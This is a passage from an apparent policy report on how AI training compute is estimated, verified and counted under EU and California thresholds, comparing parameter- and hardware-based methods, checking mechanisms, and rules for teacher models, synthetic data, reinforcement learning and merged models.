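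| Estimate for Llama 3 405B | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-based, simple | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameter-based, detailed | Adds attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, Meta's utilisation | Chip-seconds × 989 trillion × 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, assumed utilisation | Chip-seconds × 989 trillion × 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Peak capacity | Chip-seconds × 989 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 |
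| Peak capacity at the 8-bit speed | Chip-seconds × 1,979 trillion | 2.2 × 10^26 |

With Meta's utilisation figure, the hardware-based estimate is 18% higher than the simple parameter-based one. Attention explains part of the gap, and interruptions may explain much of the rest. Meta had 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours, and reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training. If the model card's hours include the remaining time, up to a tenth of them were not spent on useful training, and removing a tenth lowers the estimate to 4.05 × 10^25. Meta doesn't specify in the card whether the hours include interruptions or fine-tuning.

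Assuming the chips ran at full speed causes a much larger error. The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware approach as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak operations, and does not mention utilisation. Applied literally to Llama 3 405B, this method gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which would put the model over the American states' threshold. The Forum suggests the approach partly for initial assessments, and it can rule models out, because a run that would stay below a threshold at peak capacity must have a real total below it too.

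A regulator that knows the chips and hours but not the utilisation can estimate little more than a range for training compute. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60%, which gives a range of 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3 405B.

Even a reported percentage can mislead, because developers don't all measure it against the same peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average training speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100 chip. That is 56% of NVIDIA's peak, but 70% of a lower figure for the speed the chip can reach in practice. Multiplying NVIDIA's peak by 70% would overstate the compute by about a quarter.

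The two estimates may also be less independent than they look. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* sets out the usual calculation of utilisation: tokens processed per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the chips' peak speed. The operations per token come from the parameter-based formula. When a developer puts this utilisation into the hardware-based estimate, the peak speed cancels out and leaves tokens times operations per token, which is the parameter-based estimate. Agreement between the two then shows only that the developer did the arithmetic correctly. An independent check needs chip-hours or utilisation from another source, such as a cloud company's bill or the chips' own activity counters.

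### Choices that move the number

Some of the largest differences come from mixture-of-experts models, which have many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 operations, while counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues count active parameters, since the chips do no work for the rest. The European Commission's formula uses total parameters, but its guidelines offer it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and include no formula for mixture-of-experts models.

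One-bit networks could produce an even larger gap. In a network such as BitNet, each parameter takes one of very few values, so the chip can replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in the formula could fall from 6 to as low as 0.16, but they derived this from energy use, not from a count of operations. In their source, a multiplication and an addition together take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet. Dividing 6 by the ratio of the two, 38.3, gives 0.16.

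An addition that takes little energy is still one operation. If a network needed all the additions but no multiplications, the coefficient would be about 3. For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a coefficient of 6 gives 2.7 × 10^25 operations and a coefficient of 3 gives 1.35 × 10^25, both above the EU threshold. A coefficient of 0.16 gives 7.2 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations that the chips perform, which the 0.16 figure doesn't do. A footnote in their study describes the figure as an estimate for running such a model, not for training it.

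Number formats matter mainly for the hardware-based estimate. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission and the Forum both count operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to the 8-bit format can double its count in the same chip-hours. Counting them equally is defensible if capability depends mostly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with as many 16-bit operations.

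Using the wrong peak speed makes the count wrong. A developer that trains in 8-bit numbers, measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then multiplies by the 16-bit peak will report half its real total. When jobs in different formats share a chip, current tools can't separate their utilisation, so Erben and colleagues would apply the speed of the shortest format to all of them and accept that the total may be too high. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, half of them on integers, might also count as only 8 × 10^24.

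Specification sheets can also mislead because the H100 has more than one listed peak speed. For one version of the chip, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a peak of 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,671 trillion with "2:4 sparsity", a mode in which two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. The higher figure includes the skipped multiplications, so it is wrong for an ordinary run, and also for a sparse run if the rule counts only operations on non-zero parameters. The lower figure is 16% below the 989 trillion that NVIDIA gives for the H100 in its Llama benchmark, so a regulator also needs to know the exact version of the chip.

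Some developers recalculate intermediate results to save memory, and the Commission and the Forum both exclude these recalculations from the count. A hardware-based estimate includes them if it uses hardware utilisation, which covers every operation the chips perform, but not if it uses model utilisation, which covers only the operations the model needs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips with 57.8% hardware utilisation and 46.2% model utilisation. Using the hardware figure instead of the model figure would raise that run's total by 25%. The choice matters less for Llama 3 405B, because Meta did not recalculate when training on texts of 8,192 tokens.

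When developers add an ability such as image recognition to an existing model, they often freeze some parameters, so training leaves them unchanged. Frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass, and the software usually has to pass the error back through them. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 80 billion of them frozen, that trains on a trillion tokens, the total is 4.4 × 10^23 operations, compared with 6 × 10^23 if nothing were frozen. If all the frozen layers come before the ones in training, the error doesn't have to pass through them, and each frozen parameter needs only two operations per token.

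For runs on several types of chip, the Commission tells providers to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and multiply by average utilisation. This is accurate only if utilisation is about the same on each type. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 A100 chips at 50% utilisation and 10,000 H100 chips at 35%. With a simple average of 42.5%, the Commission's method gives a total 10% higher than calculating each type separately and adding the results. The error is within the Commission's 30% margin, but it is easy to avoid by using the separate calculations.

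### What a comparison of 23 models can show

Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to compare the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail. On average the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. With so few models and so much variation, the long-run average could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 1.7.

The standard deviation is more informative than the average because it shows how widely the gaps varied. If the gap is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, as the study's calculation implies, it can't be less than 1. An average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68 then mean that at least one model had a gap of about 2.5 or more, though most probably had much smaller gaps. Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found a maximum difference of a factor of two. The average and standard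 deviation suggest that this maximum is too low.

They also report that one set of estimates explains about 90% of the variation in the other. A fit this good is easy to get when some models used thousands of times as much compute as others, and it is weak evidence that two estimates will fall on the same side of a threshold.

The sample consists of models whose developers chose to publish their training details and had little reason to understate them. It is therefore evidence about honest measurement, not about what a company would report if it wanted to stay below a legal threshold. Some of the agreement may also come from utilisation figures that developers calculated with the parameter-based formula.

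Even a 1.4-fold gap between estimates matters for developers close to the EU threshold. The European Commission lets providers choose their method, so a provider with estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 could report the lower figure if it honestly judged that figure accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues' proposal to average the two estimates would remove this choice.

### Ways to check a declared total

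A developer could give a false total for a run it has declared, or it could fail to declare a run. Most methods of checking are better at catching one than the other.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired estimates | Slips, and false figures that don't fit together | False figures that do fit together, and undeclared runs | A right to demand training records |
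| Cloud companies' records | Rented compute that the developer can't account for | Work split between clouds, or done in the developer's own data centre | A duty on cloud companies, many of them abroad |
| Registers of large clusters | Companies that could carry out an undeclared run | What the chips were doing | Disclosure duties for owners or chip sellers |
| Inference from performance | Models far better than their declared compute suggests | Small understatements | None for a public model |
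| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Anything insiders don't notice or won't report | Protection against retaliation |
| Auditors and inspectors | Totals that don't match the original logs | Runs and logs that the developer hides | A right of access, with penalties for refusal |

A second estimate can reveal a problem with the first, as an example in the Commission's own guidelines shows. To help justify the 10^23 threshold, the Commission lists a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, it estimates that this amounted to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. For the parameter-based formula to give the same total, the model would have needed 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the Commission gives for any other language model on the list. Perhaps the real utilisation was much lower, or the chips were also doing other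 work, such as running a teacher model.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between a developer's two estimates of the same run as evidence that it has broken the rules. Since honest estimates usually differ by much less, a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a factor of two or three. A developer that cheats carefully would still pass, because it supplies all the numbers and can lower the token count and the chip-hours together.

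Electricity use offers a partly independent check, and the AI Act requires providers to document energy consumption. At the 700 watts per chip listed on Meta's model card, the chips alone would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours over 30.84 million chip-hours. A meter reading near that level would support Meta's count of hours, but it would not establish the chips' utilisation. An energy figure that the developer calculated from the same hours would not be independent evidence for them.

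In the EU, the Commission can already demand these records. According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documentation from providers, who can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office's first formal requests did not concern compute totals. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

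### Evidence from cloud companies and chip owners

Cloud companies could supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies already have much of what a regulator would need, because they keep billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They could probably use these records to tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size. Without seeing the customer's code and data, they could not check what data a model trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

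These records mostly give an upper limit, so they can show that a declared total is too high, but a developer trying to avoid the law will declare one that is too low. If a company has rented enough chips for 5 × 10^25 operations and declares 9 × 10^24 for a model, it may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers. To find out, the regulator would have to ask the company to account for the difference.

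A developer could also split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations between two cloud companies, so that each saw only 6 × 10^24. Many of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely with a company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, but those companies would then be checking their own work.

Erben and colleagues say the main legal difficulty in Europe is that about 75% of data centres are outside it. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the data and gives it to the regulator as proof. This would help honest developers show that their totals are right, but a dishonest developer would not ask for the data.

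To find undeclared runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips to carry them out. They could keep a register of large clusters and their owners, or require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100 chips. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 405B reach about a sixth of that speed, yet at 40% utilisation they would pass the EU threshold in 18 days.

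A register meant to support the EU threshold would therefore have to include much smaller clusters. Even 2,048 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 143 days at the same utilisation, and training runs of two to four months are already normal. Public announcements and chip-sales records could help fill the register, and Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and energy tracking as ways to find undisclosed clusters. They would keep the more intrusive methods for companies suspected of persistent fraud. Finding a cluster doesn't show what its owner used it for.

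### Evidence from the finished model

A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Meta's forecasts show that the relationship between compute and performance can be quite reliable within one company. The company trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, then used them and some older models to predict the full model's score on a set of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low.

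Running the calculation in reverse, to infer compute from loss, is much less precise because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3%, misjudging the expected loss by 3% changes the inferred compute by a factor of two. Better training methods can also explain a surprisingly good result, so one is a reason to request records but doesn't prove that the declared total is false. This kind of check could miss a developer that used 1.3 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24.

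### Evidence from people with access

Someone who worked on a training run may know that its declared total is false even when all the documents agree. The AI Office has a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can stay anonymous while tracking a report and answering follow-up questions. An engineer would only need to give the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens for a first estimate of the run's compute.

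Companies that build on another firm's model can use an AI Office channel to complain about breaches of general-purpose model providers' duties, but the Office's complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover those duties. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's whistleblower directive applies to reports under the AI Act, and leave open whether it protects people well enough. Whistleblowing works best against deliberate concealment that many people know about, but a company can limit who sees the full total. Whistleblowing is also much less likely to uncover an honest mistake in a spreadsheet.

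An auditor with access to the original logs could compare the declared hours with the hours recorded by the job-scheduling software, and trace the token count back to the data. The auditor would probably have to work from samples or averages, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, and the logs for individual chips would be enormous.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules would let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

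With access to the weights, the Commission could confirm how many parameters a model has, but it would need training records to confirm how many tokens the model was trained on. Its evaluation unit is too small to check every declared total this closely, so it would have to choose cases using weaker evidence, such as a large gap between estimates or a whistleblower's report.

In the longer term, chips could record their own activity. Erben and colleagues describe one proposal that combines logs on each chip with regular inspections and tracking of chip sales. This could expose false totals and undeclared runs without relying on the developer's word. But the technology isn't ready, and a complete system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

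## Which training runs and auxiliary models belong in the total

Even a complete log of every chip's activity wouldn't show which runs to count toward a particular model. Developers run experiments, abandon branches, reuse old weights and train some models only to help train others. Published rules differ more on which of these runs to include than on how to measure a single run. For the hypothetical project below, four of these rules give totals ranging from 7 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

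### Eight items under four rules

The table compares the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, the European Commission's final guidelines, and the full count that Casper and colleagues propose.

| Item | Forum | Erben and colleagues | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Left out | Left out | Left out if their only use is what people learn from them | Counted |
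| Teacher models | Not mentioned | Training left out; running the teacher counts if its output is specific to the student | Training left out; running the teacher to make private data counts | Training and running both count |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out if other models could use it | Counted unless public, including rejected samples | Counted, including bought data |
| Reinforcement-learning samples | Not mentioned | Counted | Not named, but apparently counted | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
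| Merged models | All counted if trained further together | Shared base counted once, plus each branch's own training | All counted | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
| Mixtures built from finished models | All counted if trained further together | Only the largest model counts | All counted | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
| Open base models | Not mentioned | Counted, like other reused weights | Counted | Left out, unless the developer released them in the previous six months |
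| Later updates | Only the best version in each period needs reporting | Counted, with no rule for when an update makes a new model | Added to the same model's total | Left to lawmakers |

Some of these entries differ from Casper and colleagues' descriptions of the other rules. They say the Forum excludes open resources, but its brief does not mention them. They also read the brief as letting developers leave a teacher model's training out of the total. This inference is fair because the Forum treats separately trained models as one model only if the developer later trains them together.

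They say the Commission counts the compute used to train teacher models, but they were writing about its consultation draft. In that draft, the European Commission (2025) counted work "directly feeding into the training of the model" and gave synthetic data generation as an example. The draft did not mention training the teacher, and the final guidelines expressly exclude it.

### Samples from reinforcement learning

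The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example of how much the samples can matter. For each move, its neural network picked out promising options, and a search explored the positions they could lead to, using the network to evaluate them. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and the network then learned to predict the search's results.

Erben and colleagues report that generating a move this way took 540 times as many operations as learning from it (5.4 × 10^13 against 10^11). Learning from a position takes roughly three times as many operations as evaluating it, which implies about 1,600 evaluations for each move. At this ratio, a rule that counted only the learning would count a run of 10^25 operations as less than 2 × 10^22.

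Erben and colleagues count the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's search because the search results depended on how well the network played at that moment. But many samples are only partly reusable, so a yes-or-no test of reusability doesn't fit them. Earlier Go programs learned from games between human experts, so another developer could probably have learned something from AlphaGo Zero's games too.

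Most language models generate their samples without such a search, so the imbalance is smaller. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Learning from it takes about eight in a common setup, which *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes as two forward passes (one through the model and one through a fixed reference model) and one backward pass. If the developer trains on every token the model writes, writing accounts for a fifth of the operations. Writing takes more operations than learning once the model writes more than four tokens for each one it learns from. This can happen if the developer discards attempts at tasks that the model always solves or never solves.

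In preference training, a small change in procedure can take the same kind of sample out of the count. The research institute AllenAI used direct preference optimisation on its Tülu 405B model, starting from a version that had already been fine-tuned, called the reference model. AllenAI collected prompts, had the reference model and several outside models answer them, and used another capable model to score the answers. It then paired better answers with worse ones. The training software compared each answer's probability under the model being trained and under the reference model, and adjusted the trained model's parameters to favour the better answer.

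Erben and colleagues reach their figure of 5 × 10^20 operations by multiplying 405 billion parameters by 150 million tokens and counting eight operations for each parameter and token. Six of the eight are for the training and two are for the reference model. The original model took about 80,000 times as many operations in total. The study reports that the method raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2, so a step can have a visible effect on a model while adding almost nothing to its compute total.

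The study's test counts the compute used to calculate the reference model's probabilities, because those probabilities would be no use for training another model. It excludes the compute used to produce the answers and scores, even for answers the reference model wrote, because other developers could reuse them. The compute behind a model's own scored answers therefore counts only if the developer collects them during training, not if it collects them all beforehand. The study has no rule for a developer that collects a large batch, trains on it and then collects another. The amounts are too small to matter for Tülu, but a large reinforcement-learning run that alternates in this way could have two very different totals, depending on whether the answers are counted.

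### The three costs of synthetic data

Unlike human-written data, synthetic data takes compute to produce, both to train the model that writes it (the generator) and to run that model. Everyone counts the compute used to train the new model on the data. The Commission adds the compute used to run the generator if the data is private, and Casper and colleagues also add the compute used to train the generator, unless it is free and open.

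Rejected samples make the generator's compute hard to define. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 2 × 10^14 operations per answer, and the developer wants to keep a billion of them. Keeping the best of every 10 answers takes 2 × 10^24 operations, while keeping the best of every 100 takes 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on the billion kept answers takes 3 × 10^23 operations in either case.

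The Commission counts the compute used to generate every sample, including the rejects, because the developer could not have found the good ones without generating the rest. This is reasonable for a developer that generates its own data, but a company that buys the data may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The consultation draft would have accepted a reasonable estimate, but the 30% margin in the final guidelines is hard to meet when the rejection rate could be 90% or 99%.

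Some datasets have too many sources to trace. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers whose creators used 17 models. Many were closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute.

A developer that keeps good records still has to decide which of the recorded work to include in the total. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models entirely on synthetic data, lists 16,044 H100 chip-hours. Generating text took 10,804 of them, but producing the final dataset took only about 6,145. At least 4,600 chip-hours were therefore spent generating text that is not in the final dataset.

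Under the Commission's rule, those hours would count if the developers generated the text as candidate training data and then rejected it, but not if it came from a failed experiment. The two cases can look the same in a log. The Commission would exempt the hours anyway because the developers released the dataset. The chip-hours also omit the developers' use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare examples for their auxiliary models. Casper and colleagues would count that use.

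The paper divides the compute used for the final dataset among the four models trained on it, which gives each about 1,536 chip-hours. If a fifth model used the same data, each share would fall to 1,229. A model's total could therefore fall after its release, even if the model itself hadn't changed. None of the four rules covers how to divide the compute for shared data.

### Teachers and other auxiliary models

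A teacher model can generate text for the student to train on, or it can supply soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. Erben and colleagues give soft labels as an example of computation that counts because it depends on the student, but this fits badly with their own test. If the teacher is run on a fixed body of text, its probabilities are the same whatever the student has learned, and the developer could store them for another student. They depend on the student only if the teacher is run on text that the student generated. In the study's annex, Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs separate treatment.

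A count that includes running the teacher but not training it leaves out most of the computation behind the student. Suppose a teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens assesses one trillion tokens for a student. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter for each token and training it took six, so running it takes about 2% as many operations as training it did. In an experiment in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, an 8-billion-parameter teacher replaced a reference model the size of the 4-billion-parameter student. By the usual formulas, this adds 25% to the operations in each update. But training steps soon took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student learned to write shorter answers.

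There is a good case for counting the teacher's training as well. If only the student's training counts, DistilBERT seems to have nearly matched its teacher with 3% of its teacher's compute. Including the teacher's training raises the figure to 103%, which is much closer to the compute needed to produce the student.

The case for counting a teacher model's training compute in a student's total is weaker when one teacher is used to train many students. If a company distils ten small models from one large one, a full count adds all of the teacher's training compute to each of them, unless the rule divides it up. A very small student would also have a higher total than its teacher, even though it may have learned only a fraction of what the teacher could do.

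Some auxiliary models are trained alongside the main one. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Erben and colleagues count the training of both. The same reasoning seems to apply to a value function, a model that learns during reinforcement learning to predict how well an attempt will turn out. But the European Commission lists value functions among the auxiliary models whose training need not be counted. If the value function is as large as the main model, training it can take about as much computation as training the main model on the same samples.

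The Commission doesn't specify whether running a reward model counts toward the total. *Thomson*, which follows the Commission's hardware-based method, includes it. In each reinforcement-learning stage, its developers set aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips for a model that judged the answers, and they counted those chips separately, as running for the whole stage. This seems right, since the main model couldn't have learned from its answers without the scores, but another developer could read the guidelines differently.

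### Merged models and mixtures

Developers sometimes average the weights of several models to produce one that combines their strengths. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to specialise one copy in mathematics and the same again to specialise another in biology, then merges the two. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and each specialisation once, for a total of 8 × 10^25. Adding the totals of the two specialised models would count the base twice and give 1.3 × 10^26.

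The study acknowledges that even the lower figure may overstate what merging achieves, because capability rises less than the compute suggests. It also warns that a rule can discourage developers from using a useful technique. The compute spent on the biology branch counts in full if the developer merges it, even for a small improvement, but not at all if the developer abandons it, so a developer close to a threshold might discard the branch.

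Developers usually train a mixture-of-experts model as a whole, but they can also build one from models they have already trained. In that case, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of those models. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each would count as 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, although their sum is 9 × 10^25.

They justify this rule by comparing such a mixture to an ensemble, a system that sends each question to whichever of several models is likely to answer it best. An ensemble can do little that its members could not do separately. But a developer that builds a mixture normally trains it further, and the parts may then learn to work together. The rule also fits poorly with others in the same study, which add up the compute when a developer merges models or combines separately trained text and image models. The authors point out that a developer could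 hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and they would reconsider the rule if this happened.

The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the original models. Its consultation draft named mixture-of-experts models, while the final guidelines refer more generally to reusing existing weights. This rule is harder to exploit, but combining ten similar models trained on much the same data probably won't produce a mixture as capable as one model trained with ten times the compute of each.

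### Base models and later updates

Whether to count an open base model depends mostly on whether the total should describe the finished model or the resources one developer used. The Commission and Erben and colleagues both count reused weights. Casper and colleagues exempt open weights, partly because the records for those weights are often inconsistent and partly because anyone can already use them.

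The Commission's consultation draft had a stricter rule for companies that modify another company's model. The modifying company would have taken on the duties for models with systemic risk if the compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 operations, and if the company could reasonably be expected to know the original total. This rule would have covered a company that takes another's model from 8 × 10^24 operations to 1.05 × 10^25. The final guidelines leave that case open because they kept only the one-third test.

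Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations to modify its own model would normally have created a new model under the systemic-risk rules. The final guidelines instead treat all the provider's later work as part of the original model. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold by giving each large update a new name, but a model updated for years will accumulate compute even if its early training no longer contributes much.

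Casper and colleagues do not recommend a rule for updates, but they point to SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill that had a second threshold for further training of a model it already covered. The reason for a second threshold is that a fairly small amount of extra training can substantially change a very capable model.

The Forum avoids the question of adding up updates, because developers would report only the most capable version in each period. However, that version may not be the most dangerous, since one with slightly lower general scores could be much better at biology.

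### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model and uses it to write synthetic data, keeping both private. It pre-trains a smaller model partly on that data, abandoning one branch along the way. It then improves the final model with reinforcement learning and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The table gives all figures in units of 10^25 operations.

| Item | Operations | Forum | Erben and colleagues | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
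|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Discarded branch | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reinforcement-learning samples | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's training | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21.5** | **7** | **9** | **10.5** | **21** |

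The model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 under every rule. The totals from the Forum and from Erben and colleagues are below California's threshold of 10^26, and the other two are above it.

The Forum's total is the least certain, because its brief mentions neither reinforcement-learning samples nor synthetic data. Counting the samples would raise it to 9 × 10^25, and adding the synthetic data would bring it to 1.05 × 10^26. The Commission's total includes the samples because its general rule covers all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues leave out the safety training only if it doesn't also affect capabilities.

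California has not adopted any of the four rules. Its law names the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting these gives 7 × 10^25 without the samples and 9 × 10^25 with them. If a regulator or court decided that synthetic data counts too, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

The totals are also sensitive to details that have little to do with how capable the model is:

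| Change to the project | Rule affected | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the synthetic data | Commission | 10.5 | 9 |
| The teacher assesses the student's own text instead of writing data in advance, at the same cost | Erben and colleagues | 9 | 10.5 |
| The teacher is another company's open model | Casper and colleagues | 21 | 12 |
| The teacher helps to train three models, and each counts a third of its training | Casper and colleagues | 21 | 15 |

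Publishing the data and changing how the teacher helps each move a total across California's threshold. The full count never falls below the threshold in these examples, but it depends most on where the teacher came from. The teacher's training is the largest item in the project, so including or excluding it is likely to change the count more than any error in measuring the other runs.

### The growing weight of reinforcement learning

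In 2024, when post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, a regulator could mostly ignore how developers counted reinforcement learning. Reasoning models have changed that. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. This reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps.

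The next table shows how this growth changes the count for a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. It assumes that generating samples uses four fifths of the reinforcement-learning compute, as in the invented project. Totals are again in units of 10^25 operations.

| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Total with samples | Total without samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
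| 1% | 8.08 | 8.02 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8.8 | 8.16 | 8% |
| 20% | 9.6 | 8.32 | 15% |
| 100% | 16 | 9.6 | 67% |

When reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, the choice of rule changes the total less than rounding the number of training tokens does. At 20%, the difference is still within the Commission's 30% margin of error. When reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, the two rules put the model on opposite sides of California's threshold, and a developer's statement that its total "includes reinforcement learning" could then mean either figure.

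If generating samples took up only a fifth of reinforcement-learning compute, as happens when a developer trains on every token its model writes, the difference in the bottom row would be 11%. Regulators therefore need to know how much of the output developers discard, but few developers publish this.

Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. That rate can't last long, because once reinforcement learning takes most of a developer's training budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. But if reinforcement learning uses 10% as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make them equal.

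The same growth makes auxiliary models more important. A developer that gives its model more tasks also needs more computation to score the attempts, and perhaps to create the tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier" that checked answers. The Commission does not count the computation used to train such models, however large it becomes.

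### Moving work outside the count

A narrow rule gives a developer a reason to move work outside the count. The developer could shift it to a teacher model, a partner, or an earlier model that it releases and then builds on. In the invented project, the Forum's rule counts 7 × 10^25 of the 2.15 × 10^26 operations, so about two thirds of the work is already excluded. Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most serious of these loopholes and think standards that leave it open may achieve little.

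Other parts of the law limit the advantage. An unreleased teacher may be subject to the AI Act in its own right, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies to others. Using the teacher to make a student that the company sells could well qualify. In California, a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a teacher would apparently be a frontier developer even if it never released the teacher. The loophole is therefore widest when the teacher is just below the threshold or belongs to somebody else. The teacher in the invented project, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside California's law.

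California's law may not cover the student model even when it covers the teacher's developer. The law requires transparency reports for new frontier models, and the student would not be a frontier model under a narrow count.

Splitting work between partners is harder to hide if the law treats them as one developer. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include companies with a formal agreement to build a model together. This definition doesn't cover cases where one company releases a model and another continues training it without such an agreement. A regulator could count all the compute behind the finished model, no matter which company used it, but this would impose duties on companies that did only a small part of the work.

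This argument is about what developers could do. Casper and colleagues base it on the general tendency of measurements to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them, and they give no example of a developer that moved work to avoid a compute law. Erben and colleagues say there is no evidence so far that developers will commonly use mixtures to stay below thresholds.

Some developers have left work out of a published figure, but the examples don't show that they did so to avoid a law. According to Casper and colleagues, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1, from which V3 partly learned. A low figure is good publicity even when there is no legal threshold to stay below. Meta trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a much larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI gives a commercial reason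 for this, that smaller models are faster and cheaper to run.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers are not using distillation, fine-tuning or split training runs to get around a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it studied had an independent technical way to check for this. Better evidence might come from internal documents, a change in training methods soon after a law took effect, or an unusual number of compute totals just below a threshold. Outsiders can't look for such a cluster because most totals are secret.

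Whether a developer meant to avoid the law matters if a regulator wants to punish it, but much less for the design of the rule. Developers already have good commercial reasons to distil large models into small ones and to generate their own training data. A rule that leaves out this work will understate the compute behind many models even if no developer tries to avoid the law.

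## What a development cost figure includes

Once a developer has decided which runs to count, it can add up their operations or their cost. To add up the cost, it puts a price on each run, and it may also include spending on things that use no compute, such as staff and data. Published figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, range from $294,000 to about $1.6 billion. These figures are mostly compatible because they cover different things.

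### DeepSeek's own figures
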